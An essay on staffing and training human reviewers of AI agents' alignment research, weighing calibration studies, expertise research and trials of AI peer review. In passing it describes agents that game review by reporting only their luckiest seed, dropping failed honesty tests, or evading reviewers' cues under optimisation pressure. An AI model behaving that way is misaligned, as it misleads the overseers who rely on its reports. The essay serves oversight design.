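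Some experts are not confident enough. Mandel and Barnes scored intelligence forecasts and found them, if anything, underconfident. Related research found this most pronounced where analysts were likely to be under the most pressure to justify their judgements. An auditor whose name goes on every verdict might hedge for similar reasons. Telling every reviewer to be less confident would make such an auditor worse calibrated, so each reviewer needs feedback on their own record.

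### What training did for forecasters

The longest experiments on improving stated probabilities come from geopolitical forecasting. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a tournament in which five university teams competed to predict world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, ran randomised experiments as part of its entry. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two seasons. Volunteers gave probabilities on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could revise their answers until a question closed.

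The researchers gave some volunteers about 45 minutes of training at the start of the season and others none. The more effective of two modules taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. In the first season, untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.40 on forecasts made midway through a question, and those who had taken this module averaged 0.36. In the second season the figures were 0.39 and 0.36. (These scores use the original Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so for yes-or-no questions they are double those in the examples above.) Training improved both calibration and resolution, and the benefit lasted through seasons of eight to ten months.

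Working together helped more than training did. In the first season, untrained members of teams, who shared information and criticised one another's reasoning online, averaged 0.33 midway through a question. Mellers and colleagues then put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams, which averaged 0.19 the following season. These "superforecasters" also worked harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The comparison can't separate the effects of their talent, effort and teammates, but their lead persisted on new questions, so it wasn't just luck. A laboratory might gain as much by finding its best-calibrated reviewers as by training the rest.

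*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four seasons of the training experiment. Less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the control group, according to the abstract, though the results section gives 12% for the second season. Training helped every year, with new questions each time. However, people who had taken part in an earlier season were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. People who made more forecasts per question did better, but they may simply have been more motivated.

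Everyone in the tournament could see their own Brier score, trained or not, so the experiments measure what instruction adds to feedback and are only indirect evidence for the effect of feedback itself. Returning forecasters showed no clear gain from a season of practice with scores. This is some evidence against the view that dedicated auditors will become better judges just by doing more reviews, especially since most reviewing at work comes with no scores.

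Later tests have been shorter. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports an experiment where two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. IARPA began a follow-up competition in 2017, but its aim was to combine human judgement with machine models, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*.

Kelly and Mandel report a less encouraging result in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024). They tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course with repeated practice tests and feedback. In one task, the analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were too narrow before the course and better afterwards. In the other task, they judged whether statements about which of two cities was larger were true or false, and said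 how sure they were. They were already underconfident on this task, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident overall but no better at knowing when they were right. The study had no control group, and half the analysts took the final test within a day or so of finishing the course, so it also provides little evidence about how long the change lasts.

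If a general course shifts confidence in only one direction, reviewers should practise on the judgements they make at work. Outcome feedback on this practice would give them the correct answers and a total score. Performance feedback would compare their stated confidence with how often they were right, as in "You said about 90% on 40 items and were right on 28." Earlier studies reviewed by Kelly and Mandel suggest that performance feedback may work better, because people who see only the answers can overcorrect or persuade themselves that they knew the answers all along.

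Such feedback needs a fair number of items. A reviewer who is right nine times in ten when saying "90%" will still get seven or fewer right out of ten about 7% of the time, so the reviewer in the first example may have been unlucky. The chance that such a reviewer would get 28 or fewer right out of 40 is below one in a thousand.

### Whether alignment reviewers can learn from experience

Reviewers will often have to rely on a sense that something is wrong long before they can say what it is. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein ask when such intuitions can be trusted. Kahneman had documented errors of judgement, while Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the person must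 have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in intensive care for newborns met both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who interviewed them found cues that were not yet in the medical literature. Picking individual stocks doesn't meet the regularity condition, because any reliable public cue would already be in the price. Kahneman and Klein said the same of long-term political forecasting. The tournament's questions closed after about three months, and evidently had enough regularity for skill to show.

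Alignment review partly meets the regularity condition. An undertrained comparison model or a result from one lucky seed is a cue that points to the same kind of flaw whichever agent did the work. But the agents change every few months, and optimisation pressure can remove a cue without fixing the flaw.

The feedback condition is harder to meet. In ordinary work, a reviewer who rejects a sound result rarely finds out, because nobody pursues it. A reviewer who passes a flawed result may see other agents build on it, which looks like confirmation. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for settings in which feedback misleads. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. A laboratory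 that trains agents to satisfy its reviewers creates a milder version of this problem, because the reviewers object less and less and could easily conclude that the research has become sound.

Confidence can't replace feedback, because people tend to be confident when their evidence is consistent, whatever its quality. Kahneman and Klein warn that evidence that is "both redundant and flimsy" produces too much confidence. Ten papers that share one untested assumption fit that description well.

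Skill also tends to be uneven across tasks. Kahneman and Klein mention financial auditors who are expert on hard data such as unpaid invoices but may do much worse with signs of fraud. An alignment reviewer could likewise become reliable at judging whether the code does what the write-up claims, but remain unreliable at judging whether an honesty test measures honesty. It would make sense to ask reviewers for a separate probability on each question and keep a separate record of their accuracy on each, because a good record on code is no reason to trust a reviewer who is 90% confident that the test measures honesty.

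### Where the right answers could come from

A team that wants to give its reviewers feedback has to find items whose answers somebody knows or can soon discover.

Planted flaws are the quickest source of feedback, but reviewers should not apply their drill percentages unadjusted to real work. In the earlier example, the reviewer's flags were right 75% of the time when half the items were flawed. If only one result in twenty were flawed, they would be right 14% of the time, and a stated confidence of 75% would be badly overconfident.

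Replications can test a reviewer's confidence on real research. Before anyone reruns an experiment, the reviewer states how likely it is to meet a threshold, such as an effect at least half as large as the original with new seeds or on another model. The team has to fix that threshold in advance and choose the experiments at random. If it reruns only the doubtful ones, reviewers never learn how often they were wrong about the work they passed with confidence.

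Suppose the team of ten reruns 40 of its 400 results each year. Each of two dedicated auditors would learn 20 outcomes a year, while each of ten part-timers would learn only four and need ten years to collect 40. The team could narrow the gap by asking everyone to predict all 40 outcomes from a short summary, though these predictions would be weaker evidence of how well people judge after a full review. Replication also misses some flaws. A test that counts apologies when the claim is about lies will give the same wrong answer when rerun.

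Testing reviewers on finished projects whose results they have not seen takes less work, because somebody has already run the experiments. Bowkis and colleagues propose using completed research to test AI agents, choosing projects that ended after the agents' training cutoff. For example, an agent could be given a project's code, meeting notes and interim documents to see how well it continues the work. A team could adapt this for people by showing reviewers the design and early logs of another group's unpublished project and asking them to predict the main result. In a small field, some reviewers will already have heard the result. The project's result may also be wrong, and a reviewer can predict a number correctly while missing that the comparison behind it was unfair.

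Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using tasks that a specialist can judge reliably but an outsider cannot, and treating the specialist's verdict as the correct answer. This could help auditors who work outside their own speciality, but it is limited to questions that specialists can judge reliably.

### Judgements without an answer key

Some of the most important judgements have no answers of this kind. One is how much a test on today's models reveals about a more capable model with a real opportunity to do harm. Reviewers can practise predicting the outcomes of honesty tests and get a score within days, but the score shows only how well they predict the tests, which may not measure honesty in deployment.

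Another skill is combining many results into one probability that a model is safe. People could practise on sets of ordinary forecasting questions whose outcomes depend on one another, much as Bowkis and colleagues propose for agents. This would show who treats related evidence as independent, but not which assumptions the papers in a particular safety assessment share or how likely those assumptions are to be false. The final estimate can't be usefully scored either, because each model is a single case and the clearest evidence that the estimate was too optimistic might be a catastrophe.

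The same goes for decisions about which research directions to pursue and whether the evidence is broad enough. A team rarely learns what it would have found in the directions it dropped.

On these questions, a reviewer's good Brier score from drills and replications is at most weak evidence that their probability deserves more weight than a colleague's. Kahneman and Klein recommend one exercise that doesn't require knowing outcomes, Klein's "premortem". Members of a team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, spend two minutes writing down why, and read out their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. Before a safety assessment goes to the people who decide on deployment, its reviewers could imagine that the model proved to be scheming and list what they must have missed. The exercise may bring out unspoken doubts, but nobody could check whether it made the reviewers' final probability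 more accurate.

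## Whether a good reviewer must keep doing research

Feedback can tell a team how often a reviewer's doubts are right, but many researchers think the doubts themselves come from doing research. Someone who has trained models knows that a run can look healthy while a bug feeds the model the same data over and over. Someone who has written a test for deception remembers how many wordings they tried before one gave a clean result. Papers contain little of this, because researchers mostly publish what worked. The knowledge also goes out of date, because alignment research changes from month to month. A reviewer who last ran an experiment two years ago learned on models that made different mistakes. This is the main argument for part-time review, and the founders of the alignment journal had something like it in mind when they opposed full-time reviewers.

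Supporters of dedicated auditors reply that finding flaws is a skill of its own. A researcher spends most of the day getting things to work, and tends to stop looking for problems once they work. An auditor has to start at that point and ask what else could have produced the result. If this skill improves with practice, full-time auditors should become better at it than part-time reviewers.

The dispute depends on how much of a researcher's judgement a person can have without doing research, and on how fast it fades.

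### Learning a field by talking to its researchers

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise that usually go together. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, and interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work as competently as those who do it, even without being able to do it. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that someone can gain interactional expertise just by spending enough time talking with specialists. Sports coaches who never played rely on it, and Collins and Evans think peer review would be impossible without it.

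Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with the imitation game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to some group sends written questions to another member and to a pretender, and tries to tell which is which. Blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Collins and Evans attribute this to immersion, since blind people live among people who talk about seeing.

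Collins took the test himself after spending about a decade among physicists who search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that they detect with laser instruments. He could not do the calculations or help build the apparatus. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how he and a specialist in the field each answered seven technical questions. Nine other specialists then read the answers. Seven could not tell who was who, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

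A transcript from 2000 better shows what such a person can do as a reviewer. Barry Barish, who directed the LIGO detector project, told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the low noise level that the 4-kilometre detectors needed, so their extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running in the configuration planned for the large detectors. It had not, and Barish agreed that a new configuration could introduce new noise, though he considered this a matter of tedious engineering. An alignment reviewer asks a similar question when a training method has been shown to work only on a small model.

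But Collins had taken his case from a disaffected LIGO scientist, and he concluded that interactional expertise is rarely enough for judgements like Barish's about detector noise. When he later tried to work out some principles of data analysis himself, he got into another heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans call the attempt futile. The imitation game also excluded mathematical questions. The equivalent test for an alignment reviewer would exclude code, so passing it would be weak evidence that somebody could find a bug in an agent's experiment.

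By 2015 Collins was attending only about one physics meeting a year, and he suspected that his expertise had faded. He took a harder test with eight new questions. This time several groups answered the questions, and several groups marked the shuffled, anonymous answers, giving each answer up to four points. The table shows the average totals, out of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from four specialists | Marks from Collins | Marks from two physicists in other fields | Marks from two social scientists |
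|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 22 | 19 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 18 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 11 | 18 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 18 | 20 |

The specialists still rated Collins almost as highly as they rated one another. The astronomers worked in the same department as the specialists and had heard their seminars, yet they scored little better than the social scientists.

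The marks people gave matter more here than the marks they received, because marking resembles reviewing. Collins's marks separated the specialists from everyone else about as sharply as the specialists' own marks did. The outside social scientists gave everyone similar scores, and one of the two physicists from other fields marked almost at random. The samples are tiny, but the pattern should worry a laboratory that plans to hire clever generalists as auditors and give them no time to learn the field.

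Collins re-examined the answers where he had marked the specialists down. One question was why a future detector should be underground. He thought the main reason was to escape changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air above, and he was sure the physicists were wrong. His explanation had been right ten years earlier, but the field had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground were the bigger problem, and he had missed the change. A reviewer who made the same mistake would be confidently flagging a correct claim as an error, only because they had lost contact with the field.

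Collins could fill gaps like that with a short conversation, but he found it much harder to recover his sense of whom to believe. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber had published a paper that linked his disputed sightings of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. It looked like a major discovery, but when Collins asked around the field, he found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility. In 2015 the software that screens submissions to the main physics preprint server still did not flag the paper as odd. By then Collins was losing this kind of knowledge himself. Of the 45 people who wrote the emails he saved from the first two days after a detection, he roughly knew 20. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years before.

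Collins and Evans conclude that interactional expertise decays unless a person keeps talking to people who do the work. If they are right, a dedicated auditor doesn't have to publish research but must sit among those who produce it, go to their meetings and hear about failed experiments. An auditing team that worked in a separate building and received only finished write-ups would lose its judgement, however many reviews it did.

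We can only guess how quickly a reviewer who stopped doing alignment research would fall out of date. Collins did so over several years, in a field that takes decades to build its instruments. The agents that produce alignment research change every few months, so a reviewer's sense of which ones tend to exaggerate, or to keep only the result from the best random seed, may be out of date once those agents are replaced.

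Agents also weaken the argument for part-timers. If a researcher describes an experiment and an agent writes the code, runs it and fixes the bugs, the researcher no longer gets the experience that judgement is supposed to come from. After a year or two, the researcher may have little more than interactional expertise too. An auditor who reads agents' logs every day might know more about how current experiments go wrong than a colleague who commissions experiments and reads the summaries.

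### What a reviewer's background predicts

If active research made people better reviewers, journals should be able to see the effect in their records. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, looked for this effect at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They surveyed 306 of the journal's regular reviewers about their careers and compared the answers with the ratings, on a five-point scale, that editors gave 2,856 reviews over four years.

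Callaham and Tercier found that little in reviewers' backgrounds predicted the quality of their reviews. Academic rank, courses in critical appraisal and having led a funded research project did not predict better reviews. Reviewers at university-run hospitals did somewhat better than others. So did those who served on an editorial board or assessed grant applications, but on only one of the two measures of quality. Reviewers within ten years of finishing their training tended to do better than more senior ones. Even combined, these facts were almost useless for predicting quality. Given one acceptable review and one unacceptable one, an editor using the study's statistical model to tell them apart from the reviewers' backgrounds would be right about 52% of the time.

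Four earlier studies largely agree. At the *BMJ*, being a current research investigator made no difference to the quality of reviews of 420 manuscripts. Being under 40 and having training in epidemiology or statistics did, but explained only 2% of the variation. At the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, the most eminent reviewers wrote the lowest proportion of good reviews and most often declined to review at all. At a radiology journal, review scores fell with the reviewer's age and had no significant connection with years spent reviewing. A study of reviewers in internal medicine found a large effect. A reviewer who was under 40, from a leading institution, known to the editor and unaware of the authors' names had an 87% chance of writing a good review, compared with 7% for a reviewer with none of these characteristics. None of the four characteristics measures how much research the reviewer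 does.

This counts against the view that good reviewers must be active researchers, but doesn't refute it. Nearly everyone in these studies had a career in medicine or research, so nobody compared active researchers with people who had stopped doing research. The emergency journal had already dropped reviewers who were regularly poor, and only 7% of the reviews were unsatisfactory, which makes any predictor look weaker. The outcome was again an editor's rating, not a count of errors found.

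The results don't help the case for full-time practice much either. The reviewers did an average of 9.4 reviews in four years. A dedicated auditor on the hypothetical team of ten would do that many in two and a half weeks, so the journals recorded nothing close to that amount of practice. Long service at the journals' low volume doesn't seem to improve reviewers. According to *Peer Review*, a guide for reviewers, Callaham and McCulloch (2011) followed reviewers at one journal for 14 years and found that most received lower scores over time. The suggested causes were cognitive change, competing duties and rising expectations among editors. Competing duties would affect part-timers most, and if rising expectations were the cause, the reviewers hadn't actually got worse.

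Callaham and Tercier suspect that skill in reviewing may be "as ill defined and hard to impart" as common sense. They advise journals to rate every review instead of guessing reviewers' skill from their CVs. A laboratory can do better by testing reviewers on work with planted flaws, which measures detection directly. Before deciding that only active researchers may review, it could give the same test to some active researchers and to some people who left research a year or two ago, and see which flaws each group misses.

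### Specialist checkers in other professions

Some professions settled this question in practice long ago by paying people to check.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employs doctors and statisticians to review the trials that companies submit when they want to sell a drug. These reviewers don't run the trials they assess, but they do analyse the data themselves. According to *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, a guide to the FDA's process, a medical reviewer may test the drug's effect in a group of patients that the company never analysed separately, or may rerun the analysis without patients who the reviewer thinks shouldn't count. If the result changes, the reviewer will probably ask a statistical colleague to repeat the work. Reviewers also check how patients were randomised and who knew which treatment they got, and go through deaths and serious side effects patient by patient.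 According to a National Academies account of the agency's audits, clinical and statistical reviewers frequently spend half their time or more on whether the data are valid.

RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, reported on researchers who described a pattern in which important trials met their main goals, but the FDA's analysis of the raw data then revealed serious risks or flaws in method. The researchers concluded that ordinary peer review is not strict enough to vet complex trial data. They describe only cases in which the agency found something, so the cases don't show what share of flaws it catches. The cases also don't show how much the reviewers' skill mattered and how much their access did. FDA reviewers have the data for each patient and can hold up the drug, whereas a journal's reviewers usually have a manuscript and three weeks. A part-time reviewer with the full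 data and enough time might have found the same flaws. The safest conclusion is that a laboratory should give its auditors, whether dedicated or part-time, the agents' logs and raw outputs and the computing time to analyse them again.

Medical journals often add a statistician to the usual reviewers. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomised trial of this practice with *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. Every paper went to two clinical reviewers, and a random half also went to a statistical reviewer. In a separate comparison, a random half of the clinical reviewers received a checklist. Two raters who did not know which group each paper was in scored 115 papers before and after review on a scale from 36 to 180.

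Papers reviewed only by clinicians improved by about 4.6 points, while those also reviewed by a statistician improved by 9 to 11. Adding the statistician improved papers by an estimated 5.5 points (95% interval 4.3 to 6.7). The estimated effect of the checklist was 0.9 points, which could have been chance. The largest gains were in statistical methods, clear reporting and study design. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, pooled this trial with another by the same team at the same journal and estimated the benefit at 0.58 standard deviations, with a wide interval of 0.19 to 0.98.

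The trial doesn't isolate the effect of statistical expertise, because the papers a statistician reviewed also had one more reviewer than the others, and a third clinician might have improved them too. One of the raters was a statistician and may have valued the changes that statisticians ask for. The scale measures how well a paper reports its research, so the trial is weak evidence of how many false results the statisticians stopped.

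Still, the trial is some of the best evidence that specialisation helps, and its specialists were part-timers. The journal used 39 of them, who worked at universities, non-profit organisations and companies and had each done about five reviews for it before. Unlike other reviewers, they looked for one family of errors in every paper. The team of ten could copy this without making anybody a full-time auditor. If one researcher spent two hours on the statistics of each of the 400 results a year, the work would take 800 hours, or about two days a week. That person would see twice as many results as a dedicated auditor who reviews 200 in full, and would have three days a week left for research.

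Undergraduates who have never worked as economists do almost all the checking of data and code for the American Economic Association's journals. The journals appointed Lars Vilhuber as their first data editor in 2018. His laboratory at Cornell University runs the code and data behind each accepted paper and compares the output with what the paper reports. Some of the students have no connection with the economics department, and their training takes about 20 hours. By Vilhuber's count, 201 students have so far worked on 2,791 manuscripts and 4,470 reports to authors. He publishes no figures on how many errors they found or missed.

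Political science offers an indirect measure of what such checks achieve. *Scaling Reproducibility* describes an AI-assisted attempt to reproduce 384 studies from the field's three leading journals. The share of papers that could be fully reproduced rose from 29.6% before the journals adopted rules on sharing data to 79.8% afterwards. The rules combined compulsory archiving with checks by the journals, and habits in the field changed over the same years, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the checks. Where the data and code were available, 237 of 251 papers reproduced in full, so most of the failures came from missing files rather than wrong numbers.

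A student who reruns an economist's code can confirm that the table in the paper comes from the data. The student is not asked whether the data suit the question, and 20 hours of training would not equip anyone to judge that. Chauvin's study, *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, proposes a similar division of labour, in which trained juniors check a trial's reporting before senior reviewers read the manuscript, though nobody had yet tested the two steps together. In alignment research, juniors could check that an agent's code runs, that the seeds match the log and that the abstract claims no more than the results support. Someone who knows the field would then have to judge whether the experiment is valid, for example whether a test meant to measure honesty does so.

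None of these cases shows whether specialists become more accurate by checking more. Radiology would be a good place to find out, because some radiologists read far more screening mammograms a year than others, and later diagnoses can show which readings were wrong. Even if high-volume readers raise fewer false alarms or miss fewer cancers, the reason could be that better readers take on more work.

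Even if radiologists clearly benefited from reading more mammograms, the finding would apply only loosely to auditors. A mammogram takes minutes to read, but an auditor will never see thousands of experiments a year. Auditors may also learn little from volume alone unless they run experiments to find out whether some of their suspicions are right.

### Appointed critics and sincere ones

Colleagues may discount a dedicated auditor's disagreement because the auditor is paid to disagree. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, ran two relevant experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

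In the first experiment, participants who all favoured a low sum discussed by computer, in groups of four, how much compensation an injured person should get. The messages from each participant's three fellow members were scripted. In some groups, one of these members argued for a high sum and seemed to believe it. In others, the same member made the same arguments after the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter later listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly listed more reasons for their original view.

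*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate could be made more effective by changing what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. The group either did not know that opinion, knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority, or knew that the advocate believed the argument. The groups discussed a management problem and then suggested solutions. Only a sincere dissenter led people to suggest more and better solutions. Even the advocate who believed the argument had no such effect, apparently because someone had asked the advocate to make it.

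That probably applies only in part to auditors, so appointing them may weaken their influence without spoiling it. A devil's advocate has to attack whatever the group prefers, while an auditor can pass a result, and will pass most of them if the work is good. The experiments also measured what people thought of next, not whether they found an error. When an auditor points out that the comparison model got a quarter of the training, anyone can check the log, so it doesn't matter who asked the auditor to look. Sincerity should matter more in fuzzy judgements, such as whether ten papers together make a model safe, because there the auditor can only try to persuade people.

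Appointed critics did better in another experiment. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options, and the researchers tracked their tendency to stay with a losing choice. That tendency fell in groups whose members had disagreed from the start and that also had an appointed devil's advocate. An appointed critic may therefore help where real disagreement already exists, by making room for it in the discussion.

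A laboratory could act on this by choosing auditors who really doubt the approach they are to examine. The Catholic Church did something similar after 1983, when it dropped the traditional post of devil's advocate, an official who had argued against candidates for sainthood since 1587. When it considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, but it had heard the case from someone who believed it. A record of approving work also helps an auditor, because colleagues have more reason to listen to an objection from somebody who approved their last four results.

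Pressure from colleagues works in the other direction. Collins writes that over his years with the physicists he came to like them and their project. He needed that closeness to learn the field, but it would have made him a gentler reviewer. The same goes for auditors who eat lunch with the people whose agents they review. It is hard to keep telling a friend that their work is wrong, and on the team of ten, two auditors share 400 reviews a year of eight colleagues' work, or 50 per colleague.

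Moving the auditors elsewhere would protect their independence but weaken their expertise. It seems better to keep them close to the research and change whom they answer to. Their manager should not be someone whose success depends on the research they review, and they should send their verdict directly to whoever makes the decision, as Anthropic's Stress-Testing team does. Part-time reviewers can't have this protection on the other four days of the week, when they share a manager with the people they review.

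### Credit, careers and turns of duty

Researchers build careers on results published under their names. After three years, a dedicated auditor on the team of ten would have done 600 reviews and might have no papers. Even good auditing leaves little to show for it, since its main result is that false claims go unpublished. Ambitious researchers may therefore refuse the post or leave it early, and the people who stay may not be the ones the laboratory most wanted.

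Paying auditors for each flaw they report would be a mistake, because it would reward them for flagging everything. Credit could instead depend on the flaws that others confirm, with a deduction for false alarms, and on drill scores that combine detection and false-alarm rates. Auditors could also sign their critiques, as the alignment journal's reviewers may sign their abstracts, or publish research on how agents' work goes wrong. Doing this research would also keep them in the field.

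The economists' data laboratory can cope with constant departures because its training takes 20 hours. It recruits a new group of students every four months and expects to lose them when they graduate. Both of its earlier pre-doctoral assistants went on to doctorates in economics, so for them the work was a step in a research career. Collins, however, needed years to reach his level, and a laboratory that loses an auditor with that kind of knowledge can't find a replacement in a term. With two dedicated auditors, one resignation also removes half the team's capacity to review, compared with a tenth if everyone reviews part-time.

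The post could also lose funding. The data editor expects the association to cut his budget, even though his laboratory handles about 400 articles a year. Any department that succeeds by preventing problems will find it hard to defend its costs, and so would an auditing team in an AI laboratory under commercial pressure.

Rotation avoids the worst of the career problem, since nobody gives up research for long, and it limits how out of date an auditor can get. But every change of auditor loses working time. Suppose a new auditor works at half speed in the first week, while learning the tools and picking up unfinished reviews. That loses 20 hours, or two reviews. With ten-week terms, ten people start each year, so the team loses 20 of its 400 reviews. If each person also works at half speed for a week on returning to their own research, that loses another 200 hours. Twenty-week terms would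 halve both losses, but each person would then audit only once in two years, with eighty weeks between terms.

The agents will have changed several times in that gap, so a returning auditor may repeat Collins's mistake and object to a problem that last year's models had. Collins thought he could have caught up on the technical points in a short conversation, so a day spent reviewing recent errors and doing a drill made from them might be enough. With twenty-week terms, the team can also replace one auditor every ten weeks, so that a newcomer always works beside someone who is halfway through.

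Permanent auditors could instead keep one day a week for their own experiments. The two auditors would then complete 320 reviews a year instead of 400. To catch as many flaws as before, they would have to detect a quarter more of the flaws in the work they review, for instance 60% instead of 48%, which is a lot to expect from one day of research a week. The arrangement looks better if they spend the day rerunning results they have just reviewed, because they would practise the field's methods and find out whether their verdicts were right.

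Nobody knows the best length for an auditor's term, but a team that rotates its auditors can find out. It could give every auditor a short drill, built from errors that current agents have made, at the start, middle and end of the term. If scores are still rising in the last weeks, the terms are too short. If auditors begin to miss new kinds of error that colleagues fresh from research can see, they have been away from research too long.

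## What AI reviewers leave for people to do

In tests so far, AI reviewers have done much of the searching for errors in agents' work, but people still have to judge what the reviewers report and look for what they missed. A laboratory that struggles to find and keep auditors may hope to replace them with AI reviewers, which can read a paper in minutes for less than a dollar and don't need a career path. People would have little left to do if AI reviewers caught nearly every error and raised few false alarms.

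### What AI reviewers find

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Paul Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 types. He gave the papers to eleven systems: nine versions of general models and two commercial review services. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors for about 30 cents a paper. The worst, a service called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model again caught no additional errors, but different models caught different errors. Refine, the service that the alignment journal's founders singled out, caught 57, including more of the errors GPT-5.5 missed than any other system caught. It cost almost $9 per error caught, compared with about four cents for GPT-5.5.

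AAAI, a large AI conference, has tried AI review on a much bigger scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference gave each of the 22,977 papers in its main review round one clearly labelled review by an AI system built on GPT-5. The system examined each paper in five passes, for its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. The reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. In a separate test with 783 planted errors, the system caught 64%, while a single prompt to the same kind of model caught 43%.

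Neither test measured false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, which leaves about 44 other comments per paper, and nobody checked whether they were right. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) did check such comments in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They had three models review early drafts of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, which had published the human reviews of the same drafts. The models could open supplementary files and code, search the web and make up to five comments each. 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 comments by people and models on papers in their own fields. They judged whether each comment was correct, how significant it was and whether it was supported by enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

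| Reviewer | Comments rated correct | Average significance of correct comments (0 to 2) | Comments that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 1.39 | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79% | 1.30 | 36% |

The models' comments were wrong more often than the best human reviewer's, but their correct comments were more often important. The models' five-comment limit may have helped them, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar. A reviewer limited to five comments will leave out the typos, and the human reviews averaged almost nine comments. We can't calculate a detection rate from the ratings because the study planted no errors.

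The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for work that people tend to skip. They mentioned statistics and methods in 45 of 132 favourable remarks, and reading the authors' code in 28. On a physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared an equation in the text with the published code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had run. The expert who rated this comment was impressed, and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes too long. Checking code is probably the most useful thing an AI reviewer can do for agents' research, because the code and logs often contain the evidence of cheating.

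AI reviewers also notice different things from people. A single model made about 27% of a given human reviewer's criticisms, and a second human reviewer made about 26%. Three models together commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that the human reviewers commented on, but made only 46% of the same criticisms. About a quarter of the models' comments matched nothing in any human review, and 82% of those were correct.

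AI reviewers' comments overlap more than people's do. When Kim and colleagues paired each comment by one reviewer with each comment by another, about 21% of the pairs from two models made the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. Part of this gap comes from the models' shorter lists. One shared point is one pair in 16 when each reviewer makes four comments, but one in 81 when each makes nine. Still, three AI reviewers provide fewer than three separate opinions. Litvak's models complemented one another better, perhaps because they could list dozens of problems per paper instead of only their top five.

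### Noticing what is missing

In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For one of them, he deleted a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and its sentence saying that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without those statements, a careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked.

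The figure of seven errors in a hundred depends on the mix of errors Litvak chose, and he warns that nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. Omissions could be common in agents' research. An agent that reports only its luckiest random seed can write a paper in which every sentence is true. So can an agent that abandons one of seven honesty tests and reports only that the model passed the other six. To catch these omissions, a reviewer has to know what a complete account would contain.

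AI reviewers also say that papers are missing things they contain. Scientists in Kim and colleagues' study made 260 complaints about the models, and 37 were about this error. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper devoted an equation and several lines to that correction. Kim and colleagues think the models lose track of details when they summarise long papers with many supplementary files.

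False reports of this kind are easy to deal with, because anyone can look for the supposedly missing passage. Real omissions are harder, though a checklist should help with the predictable ones by having an AI reviewer check, for every result, how many seeds the agent ran and which tests it dropped. People would then mainly look for gaps that nobody thought to put on the list, such as an obvious control experiment that the agent never ran. Someone who has done similar experiments is more likely to notice that it's missing.

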